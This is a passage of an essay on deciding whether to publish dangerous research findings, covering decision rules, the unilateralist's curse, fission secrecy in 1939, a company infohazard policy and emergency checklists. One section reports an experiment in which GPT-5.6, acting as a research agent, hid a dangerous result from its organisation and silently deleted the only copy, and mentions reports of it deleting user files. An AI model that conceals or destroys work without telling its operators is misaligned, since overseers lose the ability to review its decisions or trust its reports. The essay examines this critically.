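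For the AI team, the first condition clearly holds. The fourth holds if experts can describe a believable path from cheap training to catastrophe. The third may rule out publishing, if −1,000 is unacceptable and the others are merely bad. But it gives little reason to prefer withholding to sharing, because a team that can't accept −400 is unlikely to accept −300. The second condition probably fails too, since university researchers would care about the 150 units of benefit. The conditions therefore give the team a case for not publishing, but not for complete secrecy.

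Gardiner's conditions therefore meet much of Sunstein's objection, because they limit the principle to cases where one option is clearly safer than the rest. When every option could end in disaster, the team needs another rule.

### A plan that works in many futures

Lempert and his colleagues developed robust decision making for this kind of problem. Analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well under many forecasts, rather than the best plan under one. They use a computer to test each of several candidate plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then find the conditions in which the most promising plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

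The AI team could do a small version by hand, treating each possible chance of catastrophe as a separate future.

| Chance of catastrophe | Publish | Share | Withhold | How far sharing falls short of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 188 | 144.5 | −3 | 43.5 |
| 5% | 140 | 122.5 | −15 | 17.5 |
| 20% | −40 | 40 | −60 | 0 |
| 50% | −400 | −125 | −150 | 0 |
| 80% | −760 | −290 | −240 | 50 |

Sharing is at most 50 units worse than the best option at any probability of harm up to 80%. Publishing is 520 units worse than the best option at 80%, and withholding is 191 units worse at 1%. Sharing is the robust choice so far, but the team still has to work out what would make it fail.

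An obvious answer is a leak, which we assume would have the same results as publication. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, sharing is at least as good as the other options however likely a leak is. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, sharing is better than withholding only if the chance of a leak is below about 9%. It is therefore more useful for the team to investigate how well the defenders keep secrets than to investigate the probability of catastrophe.

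The research team can also improve the plan. It might tell two trusted groups first and add others only if nothing leaks. It could also agree to publish advice on defences as soon as a rival announces the method. Robust decision making often produces plans like this, where the early steps make sense in most futures and the later steps depend on what happens.

The analysts still have to choose the futures, and they can't test a plan against a danger they haven't imagined. They also shouldn't treat the proportion of futures in which a plan does best as the probability that it's right. Sharing might do best in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures only because the analysts included many that favour it.

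### Keeping the choice open

A team can publish a withheld method later but can't recall a published one, so the more cautious options have a value that the payoff table leaves out. In a 1974 paper on developing wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice can't be undone and people expect to learn more, it can be worth giving up some expected benefit to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

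Suppose a short study would tell the AI team for certain whether its method is harmless. The team would then publish the method if it is harmless and withhold it otherwise. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of waiting for the study is 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 300, or 175, compared with 140 for publishing now. With a 20% chance, it is 100, compared with 40 for sharing now. Waiting gains 35 units in the first case and 60 in the second. If the delay reduces the value by only 10 units, the team should wait in both cases, so it doesn't have to settle which probability is right.

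Waiting has this value only if the team will learn something that could change its decision. A real study would also be less reliable than this one, so the gain would be smaller.

In 2013, *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* made a reversible decision of this kind. Researchers had found what they thought was a new botulinum toxin that existing antidotes couldn't neutralise. The journal published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote was available. Imperiale and Casadevall report that later work showed the existing antidotes did neutralise the toxin. The journal could then reconsider. If it had printed the sequence and the danger had been real, it couldn't have undone the decision. But while the sequence was secret, other scientists couldn't check the claim, and if the toxin had been as dangerous as it seemed, they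 couldn't have started work on an antidote.

A pause in research is also easier to start than to end. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause by almost eight months and did not declare it over until a year after announcing it. The extra time let governments work on rules for the research.

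### Others may publish first

A team that withholds a result can still decide later whether to publish, but only while nobody else publishes it first. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that the two laboratories behind the H5N1 papers worked independently. If one had kept its result secret, the other could still have revealed much the same thing.

The AI team can include the chance of a rival publishing first in its calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a rival's publication during the study would have the same consequences as the team's own. Waiting is worth 100 if no rival publishes and −40 if one does, while sharing now is worth 40. The team should wait only if the chance of a rival publishing first is below about 43%. If a rival has a 10% chance of publishing in any given month, the chance of being overtaken during a five-month study is 41%,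 so the team should wait. For a six-month study the chance is 47%, and the team should share at once.

With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the team would have published anyway, so if a rival published first, the team would lose the credit but the public would be no worse off. Researchers who say they must hurry because others are close should therefore explain what harm a delay would do to anyone besides themselves.

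If the rumour about the rival is true, the AI team has about a week, which is too short for a useful study. It may still have time to warn a few people who work on safeguards. Warning them would give up some secrecy, but the team could still choose to publish later. It could then study the danger while they prepare defences.

### Which rules can go on a form?

Some of these rules need little more than a careful reader, while others need someone who can build and test a model.

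| Rule | What the user must supply | Suitable for a checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Mild precaution | A serious possible harm | Yes, as a reminder not to dismiss it for lack of proof |
| Maximin | The worst result of each option, in order of severity | Yes |
| Gardiner's conditions | Four judgements about the case | Yes, with written reasons |
| Keeping a choice open | What the team can't undo, what it will learn by waiting, and when | Yes, with a date and an event that would end the wait |
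| Minimax regret | A value for every outcome, and a complete list of options | Partly; the sums are easy but the values need an analyst |
| Break-even probability | A value for every outcome | Partly; an analyst can calculate the threshold in advance |
| Robust decision making | A model, many futures and several candidate plans | No |

Maximin is the easiest rule to write down, but it would be a poor default. Requiring every researcher to choose the option with the least bad worst case would block many useful findings, because almost any researcher can imagine their finding leading to disaster. A designer could put Gardiner's four questions first and allow maximin only when all four answers are yes.

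The questions about reversibility would be a better default, since they help even when nobody agrees about the danger. A form can require researchers to name the fact they are waiting for and the date by which they expect to know it. If they can't, they are delaying without a plan, and the form should direct them to someone who can help them make one.

An institution that often sees similar discoveries could also pay an analyst to work out break-even probabilities once. Reviewers would then mark on a form whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below, say, 1 in 13, which is easier than estimating the exact chance. If their answers fall on both sides of that line, they should take the case back to the analyst. If they instead averaged probability estimates as far apart as the two for influenza, the result would depend almost entirely on the larger one.

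## Should the finder decide alone?

When several people hold the same dangerous finding and disagree about the risk, the least worried of them can decide for everyone by publishing it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* shows that a group in this position will act too often, even if all its members care only about the common good (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013; later version in *Social Epistemology*, 2016).

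### Five teams with the same finding

Suppose five teams have made the same finding, and it is too dangerous to publish. Each team has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and will publish if it makes that mistake. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten teams the chance is 65%, and with 20 it is 88%, even though each team's error rate is unchanged. To bring the risk for five teams down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

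The curse is weaker when the teams' mistakes are related. If all five relied on the same risk assessment, they would share any mistake in it, and the chance of publication would stay at 10%.

Giving every team a veto creates the opposite problem, because one team's mistake can block a safe finding. If each team also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe finding dangerous, the results depend heavily on who decides.

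| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous finding comes out | Chance that a safe finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any team alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One team, chosen by lot | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five, unanimously | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote makes few mistakes of either kind, but the teams can't vote until they know about each other.

### How to lift the curse

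Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They describe three ways to follow it: talking to the others, working out what the others' behaviour implies, and going along with the group.

Talking is the most natural remedy, because the teams can pool their evidence as well as their votes, but it is risky when the finding is an information hazard. If the hypothetical AI team with the cheaper training method calls its rival to discuss whether to publish, and the rumour about the rival is false, the rival learns from the call that a large saving is possible.

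A team that can't talk to the others can still learn from what they do. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a comparison to auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because the person who values an item most highly is likely to have overestimated it. Similarly, a team about to publish when nobody else has should ask whether it is the one that made the mistake.

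The effect can be large. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each team judges it correctly 90% of the time. A team that judges it safe should put the chance that it is dangerous at 10%. If the team then learns only that four others have judged the same finding dangerous, that chance rises to more than 99%.

Silence is weaker evidence than a stated judgement, because the other teams may not have the finding or may be checking their results before they publish. According to the rumour, the AI team's rival is about a week from the same result. If so, its silence so far is not evidence of whether it considers the method dangerous.

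A team can go along with the group without calculating anything. It keeps its own opinion but acts as most of the others would, or follows a law, a convention or a review board's ruling. A form can include this remedy by asking whether most people who could have made the finding would publish it. The team will often have to guess, but an enthusiastic team will at least have to consider how a sceptical one would decide.

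### When the lone dissenter is right

Deferring to the majority works badly when one team knows much more than the rest. Suppose one of the five teams consists of specialists who are wrong 1% of the time, while the others are wrong 30% of the time. If the specialists follow the majority, they will be wrong almost 9% of the time. All five teams would do better to rely on the specialists' judgment. But overconfident teams also think they are the specialists, so a team needs some evidence besides its own certainty, such as a record of correct predictions.

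History gives the objection some support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that historical experience doesn't clearly support the principle. Dissenters began many changes that people now value, often when most of their contemporaries opposed them.

But most of those dissenters did things that others could resist or correct. Critics could answer a heretical book, whereas nobody can retract the instructions for making a pathogen once they are public. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record a lone decision that killed everyone. The principle therefore makes more sense for irreversible releases than for scientific disagreement in general.

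A 2017 blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already follow the group more than their own reasoning would justify. If so, their instincts might roughly cancel out the curse, and a deliberate principle of conformity would make them conform too much.

A group can make someone abandon a correct judgement, as the psychologist Solomon Asch showed in 1951 with unanimous majorities. Allen and Levine found in 1969 that people conformed less when one partner gave the answer they believed. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), which cites both experiments, examines conformity in AI models. Earlier studies of how to reduce it had not measured what happens when the other models are right. This study tested models with both right and wrong peers and found a trade-off between resisting bad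 advice and accepting good advice.

A review board can reduce the pressure by having members write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's. A member in the minority may then find that someone else agrees. Writing first also keeps the judgements more independent, and the figures for a majority vote depend on that independence.

Deference also costs less when the majority is the cautious side, because the dissenter can keep arguing and publish later.

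### The physicists and nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The physicist Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and filed a secret patent the next year to keep the idea from spreading. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained the first clear evidence of fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction could follow, which might make a bomb possible.

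On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for those neutrons. He warned that the work might lead to bombs and suggested that they might withhold results. Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published the discovery in *Nature* in March. Szilard's group and Enrico Fermi's, both at Columbia University, had found them too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing them. The date of receipt protected their claim to the discovery, much as a published hash would now.

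At the end of March, Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that the French also hold back their papers. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. The Columbia groups then gave up and published their own papers. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Before the end of the month, German scientists had written to their government about uranium's potential as an explosive.

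One group's refusal was enough to end the arrangement, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But Joliot-Curie hadn't necessarily misjudged the danger. He had reason to doubt that the secret would hold, and Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, had agreed only reluctantly to wait. The physicists also wanted credit for their work. The arithmetic of the curse omits such motives, so rivals may publish even more readily than it suggests.

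Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. That spring, Fermi agreed under pressure from colleagues to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could be useful in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe later measured graphite that contained impurities and got a much less promising result. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered.

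In June, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, now called neptunium, and British physicists objected because the work suggested a possible new bomb material. The American physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to review papers on fission. Journal editors sent manuscripts to the committee and held back those it considered dangerous. Many of these papers appeared after the war with their original dates of receipt.

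This arrangement was still voluntary, but an author who disagreed could no longer decide alone to publish in the main American journals. It also protected authors' claims to their discoveries. Both features would be useful to AI researchers, though such a committee would have less control now because anyone can post a paper online without asking an editor.

The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

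### A company policy for AI findings

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) turns similar ideas into rules for a single organisation. Conjecture is a London company that set out to make advanced AI safer. The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It sorts projects, ideas and code into three levels.

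| Level | Who may know | How to move to a less restricted level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the whole company | Every project member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
| Public | Everyone | Not applicable |

When a project starts at Conjecture, its leader meets the "infohazard coordinator", who was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what information the project covers, in what form it already exists, who knows it and who should know it, and then choose a level of secrecy. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. A new project that could conceivably make AI more capable is secret by default.

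Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details the members have agreed to share more widely. Any member of a secret project may propose adding someone. If others object, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto someone everyone else accepts. Staff share restricted information in conversation rather than in writing where possible. If somebody asks about it, they should say that the policy prevents them from answering.

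The policy allows attempts to make public information secret again only in especially sensitive cases, because trying may attract attention. Any employee who intentionally breaks the policy, including a senior manager, loses their job. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in the chain of succession decides.

The policy fits the hypothetical AI team better than the Quickscan or the SSVC tree does, because it lists a new technique for training networks faster as an example of a presumptive hazard. The team would make the method secret, list everyone who knows it and appoint a coordinator. It could add a few people who work on safeguards to the list without telling anyone else. The team could publish only if every member and most of the outsiders they consulted agreed. It would miss the conference unless it got that agreement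 within nine days.

### How many people can keep a secret?

The company explained its caution with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that nothing leaks is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. With five people at 95%, it would be 77%. The unilateralist's curse has the same form, since there too one person is enough to release the information.

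Consulting others therefore makes a mistaken decision less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose a finder has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing something dangerous. If the finder consults two people who judge independently and equally well, and follows the majority, that chance falls to 2.8%. But if each of the two has a 5% chance of leaking, the total chance that the finding gets out, through a wrong decision or a leak, is about 12%, which is higher than the original 10%. If each has only a 1% chance of leaking, the total is about 5%. In this example, asking for advice reduces the danger only if each adviser's chance of leaking is below about 4%.

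The figures are based on the assumption that people leak independently, but their choices may be related. One talkative colleague can encourage others to talk, and a group that takes secrecy seriously can keep its less careful members quiet.

One reader of the policy pointed out that each extra person who knows a secret makes it harder to declassify, because everyone who knows it must agree. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a group of five will block a justified declassification 41% of the time, and a group of ten will block it 65% of the time. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would prevent one mistaken person from blocking declassification indefinitely.

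Another reader worried that a busy coordinator would slow down every project. If a team has to wait weeks for permission to consult someone who could help, it may finish months late. This reader suggested rules requiring the coordinator to answer quickly. A different reader proposed that staff rehearse approved statements about their work, because people who improvise may reveal too much, but the company would then have to protect a collection of sensitive statements.

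The policy also does less to prevent mistaken secrecy than mistaken publication. Staff must consult outsiders before they publish private information, but nobody outside has to approve a decision to keep something secret. The coordinator was the chief executive, who may benefit commercially when a useful technique stays inside the company. The policy can't solve the unilateralist's curse between companies, because a rival with the same technique doesn't need the coordinator's permission.

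An archived copy of the company's website from September 2025 still included the policy, but that doesn't show whether staff followed it then or follow it now. The policy provides for a quarterly review. One reader asked for a public follow-up after six months, while noting that an honest report might leak sensitive information. No such report seems to exist.

### What other laboratories have published

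In *Needed*, Kosoy (2020) called on AI safety researchers to agree on guidelines for publishing. She thought some organisations might already have internal policies but saw no sign that they shared or coordinated them. She argued that individual researchers couldn't be expected to solve the problem alone, because decisions about publishing require knowledge of how the whole field progresses as well as technical knowledge.

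One person who replied recommended talking to several senior colleagues before publishing. This keeps an organisation's least cautious researcher from deciding alone, but the least cautious organisation still decides for the rest of the field. The same person doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive policy in advance, because new insights are almost by definition unexpected.

Kosoy answered that guidelines could still direct people's attention to the right facts. She suggested rating how much progress a result makes towards each missing ingredient of powerful AI, how close it is to a practical method and how surprising it is. The AI team's method would rate highly for practicality. However, a good list of missing ingredients might itself be an information hazard, and if the list were secret, few people could use or criticise it.

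Laboratories have generally described their reviews in less detail than Conjecture did. Anthropic has said that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default. Outsiders can't tell from such descriptions who can overrule whom, or how often a review changes a decision. The RAND framework is clearer about who can overrule whom. Outside reviewers may advise in difficult cases, but the organisation's leadership decides.

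A laboratory could publish its voting rules, time limits and number of refusals without revealing any finding. Other laboratories could then see whether their own standards were much looser, which matters because the laboratory with the loosest standards determines which findings become public.

### When the finder is an AI agent

Procedures for consulting colleagues are designed for human finders. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes "AI scientists", systems that form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry them out with minimal human supervision. Human researchers coordinate partly through trust and informal conversation, but the paper argues that AI agents may need more formal arrangements. An agent that makes a dangerous discovery can consult others only through the channels its operator provides.

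*GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 13 November 2026) reports an experiment on what such agents do, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each model received a prompt in which it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. In this scenario, the agent had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message, and such reports often leaked to the military.

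The findings came from mathematics, biology and physics. Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones from the same field. The researchers tested eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use, and kept the additional findings fixed. No prompt described a finding as dangerous or mentioned weapons. In one example, the agent had proved "polynomial factoring, verified on 4096-bit inputs", and the model had to recognise for itself that a fast way to factor large numbers would break much of today's encryption.

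GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the finding without reporting it. In one of these, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary results. One report that did include the factoring result recommended treating it as a top priority. The other three models rarely deleted a finding, and always told the organisation when they did.

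The warning about leaks makes the 93% hard to interpret. An agent that believes its report will reach the military is deciding whether to tell the military as well as its employer, and a careful human might also leave the finding out. The figure therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 would hide a discovery from an organisation it expected to keep it secret. To measure the warning's effect, researchers have to compare these results with runs of the same prompt without the warning. A version in which reports leak to a newspaper could show whether the model objects to the military in particular.

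Other parts of the prompt also encourage drastic action. The agent can send only one message, so it can't ask for advice and wait for an answer. Another AI system, perhaps a copy of the same model in a different laboratory, might rediscover the result, but the prompt rules out only rediscovery by humans, which can make deletion seem to remove the danger for good. If another system did find the deleted result, nobody would have started replacing vulnerable encryption.

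The warning is a better reason to leave the file out of the report than to delete it. An agent worried about leaks could keep the proof and write that it has a sensitive result it won't describe over this channel. That would attract some attention, but people could then arrange a safer way to receive the result. Conjecture's rule that staff should admit when they are keeping a secret allows much the same thing. An agent that deletes the result and says so leaves people with less, but they at least know something is missing and can ask why.

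Silent deletion is a unilateral act because one agent decides for everyone and nobody can review the decision. Unlike ordinary withholding, destroying the only copy of a finding is almost as final as publishing it. A human scientist who burns the notes still remembers the idea and may later change their mind, but an AI agent may retain nothing once its session ends. If the agent deleted a harmless finding by mistake, the organisation will see only an ordinary report and won't learn of the error.

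The decision also resembles the veto in the five-team example. If several agents share a project's files and any of them can delete a result, one mistaken agent can destroy a safe and valuable finding. A vote may not help much if the agents are copies of one model, because copies are likely to make the same mistakes. A vote among five copies could be wrong nearly as often as one copy alone.

GPT-5.6's behaviour in the experiment may partly reflect a general tendency to delete things. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model had erased users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran without the usual protections. OpenAI has also documented that the model can take destructive actions instead of asking the user. But OpenAI described these deletions as an honest mistake involving the location of a temporary folder. In the factoring episode,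 the agent removed one particular result and left the routine files alone, which looks more like a choice than a mistake.

An operator can prevent silent deletion without deciding in advance which findings are dangerous. It can store results where the agent can add files but not erase them, and give the agent a private channel to a named person. The agent could then mark a finding as secret, leave it out of the general report and let that person decide whom to consult. The agent would have to trust that person not to leak the finding, just as human finders have to trust the people they tell. The operator should also test the model again with the channel in place, because an agent that deletes files when it has nobody to ask may behave differently when it has somebody.

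## Do structured tools help when time is short?

Consulting other people takes time, and a researcher may have only a few days to decide. A rival may be about to publish, a colleague may have let something slip, a conference may be about to close its submissions, or criminals may already be using the weakness. A procedure that takes months to work well is little use in these cases.

### Which deadlines are real?

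The finder can move some deadlines but not others.

| Source of pressure | Cost of waiting | Can the finder move the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the weakness | More people come to harm each day | No |
| The finding may leak | It comes out before anyone has prepared | Partly, by telling fewer people |
| A rival is close | The finder loses credit, and defenders lose an early warning | Only if the rival agrees to wait |
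| A conference is about to close | The finder has to submit to a later one | Yes, by missing it |
| The finder has promised a supplier a publication date | Users stay uninformed for longer | Yes, by agreeing on a later date |

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a supplier 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, but only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

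The hypothetical AI team with the cheaper training method has nine days until the conference closes and, if the rumour is true, about a week until its rival has the same result. Missing the conference would mostly hurt the team, but once the rival publishes, nobody can give defenders an early warning. The team therefore has to decide this week whom to warn, but can take much longer to decide whether to publish.

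Completing the forms in the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* would take only about an hour and a half of that week, but finding someone who can judge the answers is likely to take longer.

### How hurry affects people

People in a hurry may not notice that they have a decision to make. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at a seminary in Princeton to walk to another building and record a short talk. An assistant told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, others that the people there were ready for them, and others that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those told they were late.

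Some students were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, the biblical story of a traveller who stops to help an injured stranger, and 53% of them helped, compared with 29% of those speaking on another topic. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 40 students can't rule out that thinking about ethics makes a difference. The effect of hurry also depends on a few people, since 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10 students helped at the three levels of hurry.

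In interviews, almost all the students recalled the man as possibly needing help. Some of those who had hurried past said they hadn't thought of the scene as calling for an ethical decision. Others had apparently decided not to stop, and seemed anxious afterwards. Darley and Batson suggest that these students felt torn because the experimenter was relying on them to arrive on time.

Both reactions could occur in a research team. One team may be so busy finishing a paper that it never asks whether to publish it. Another may ask, but feel that it owes the paper to a doctoral student who needs a publication. A checklist can't help the first team unless something makes its members use it, so an institution should attach it to a step nobody can skip, such as uploading the paper.

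The students' deadline was also artificial. The assistant had invented it, and nobody would have suffered if they had arrived ten minutes later.

### Checklists for emergencies

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) tested emergency checklists with 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the rest from memory. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with checklists, so the difference wasn't due to a few unusually good teams.

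A later trial tested resuscitation teams during their normal hospital shifts. The typical team carried out 86% of the key actions with checklists and 39% without (Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*).

Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, found a smaller benefit among less experienced doctors. Eighty teams each went through three simulated emergencies, and half the teams received a folder of written instructions shortly beforehand. Teams without the folder missed or incorrectly performed 60% of the critical steps, and the folder reduced this by 9 percentage points.

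The benefit was smaller partly because teams didn't use the folder in 41 of the 120 emergencies for which they had it. When the researchers counted only the emergencies in which teams used the right page without a tutor's help, the reduction was 17 points. But this comparison is no longer randomised, and the teams that opened the folder may have been better organised to begin with.

In five emergencies, the team chose the wrong page and did worse than teams with no folder. This is weak evidence that a wrong procedure is worse than none, because Sellmann and colleagues gave any team with the wrong page a score of zero, which made the result almost inevitable. A wrong choice does waste time, however. In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department*, one team needed 161 seconds to switch to the right checklist.

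Pilots have used emergency checklists for much longer. Harvard University's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* contrasts pilots, who use a checklist when an engine fails, with surgical teams, who normally rely on memory. Pilots also memorise the first few actions for some emergencies, because they may not have time to look them up.

Even a good checklist may take more time than people have. In January 2009, a US Airways plane hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York and lost thrust in both engines. The crew began the checklist for that failure, which its designers had written for a plane at high altitude, with much more time to descend. The crew had about three and a half minutes and did not finish it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator, ahead of its place in the checklist, then landed on the Hudson River. Everyone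 survived. A dual-use procedure with a long series of reviews could fail in the same way, so its designer should put the most urgent steps first.

### One surgical checklist, two results

A checklist that improves performance in a simulator may not improve it in an ordinary workplace. Two large studies of checklists in routine surgery had different results. In these operations, the team pauses to go through the checklist before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

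*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals.

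| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Complication rate | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| How hospitals adopted the list | A local leader, training, and feedback on weak points | A government requirement to report use publicly; no compulsory team training |
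| Source of the data | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |

The eight hospitals did more than hand out a list. Three of them began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were more common. Across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province set no standard for introducing the list.

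Ontario's teams may also have used the list less than they said. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard that doubted such figures. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams completed the whole list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. If the list prevents 40% of deaths when a team completes it, and Ontario's teams completed it as often as the Dutch teams did, deaths would fall by about 16% overall, which is within the Ontario study's margin of error.

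The patients differed too. About 60% of Ontario's procedures were on patients who went home without a hospital stay, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. That can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients didn't fall significantly either.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were interested in the results. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them. *Safety of surgery*, a review of the combined analyses, found that the analyses agreed that death and complication rates were lower, but it rated confidence in their results as critically low.

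Most likely, the list helps when a hospital changes how people work, and its true benefit is smaller than the eight hospitals' results suggest. This matters for dual-use forms because conferences have introduced theirs much as Ontario did, requiring people to fill them in but giving them little training.

### How experts decide quickly

Experienced people often decide well under pressure without a written tool. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made at fires. The commanders seldom compared options. In about four-fifths of the decisions, they recognised the type of situation and thought of one action that usually worked. Sometimes they first imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they foresaw no problem.

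Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying the errors of intuition, to find out when such judgements deserve trust. In a 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. A fire commander sees many fires and soon learns whether each decision worked, but a researcher may make only one dangerous discovery in a career and may never learn whether anyone misused it.

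A researcher's confidence is therefore a poor guide, but someone else may have the experience the researcher lacks. A coordinator who has handled hundreds of software flaws can often tell when a supplier is stalling. When time is short, calling such a person may help more than spending another hour on a form. For some discoveries, such as a training method that cuts costs tenfold, nobody has comparable experience.

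Short decision trees can replace some of this experience. In a 1997 paper, *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Lee Green and David Mehr studied a Michigan hospital whose doctors sent about 90% of patients with a suspected heart attack to the coronary care unit. A tree based on their work has three questions:

1. Does the patient's heart tracing show a particular change? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
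2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, an ordinary bed is enough.
3. Does the patient have any one of a few other warning signs? If so, send the patient to coronary care; if not, to an ordinary bed.

On the hospital's own cases, the tree identified more of the real heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer false alarms. It also compared well with a statistical formula that used more information. Its exact accuracy is uncertain because there were fewer than 100 cases. The designers also knew which patients had had heart attacks, so they could choose questions that separated those patients from the rest.

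### What transfers to dangerous discoveries

Crisis checklists and decision trees for suspected heart attacks work in emergencies that recur, where people already know the right steps and soon see the results. But each dangerous discovery may be new, experts disagree about what to do, and the harm may come decades later or never. Green and Mehr used data to choose the questions in their heart-attack tree. No list of past discoveries would let a designer do the same for dangerous research.

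The tasks around a discovery vary less from case to case. Almost every finder has to work out who already knows, stop drafts from circulating, find someone to consult and keep a record. People forget steps like these under pressure, and the simulator trials measured forgotten steps. A checklist can therefore help a hurried team carry out a decision, even if it can't determine what the decision should be.

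Dryver and colleagues describe two ways to use a checklist. People can read each step and then do it, or they can make their own plan and then check the list for anything they missed. Planning first suits an unfamiliar discovery better because the team starts with the facts of the case. In the first minutes after a leak, when the priority is to contain it, reading each step first works better.

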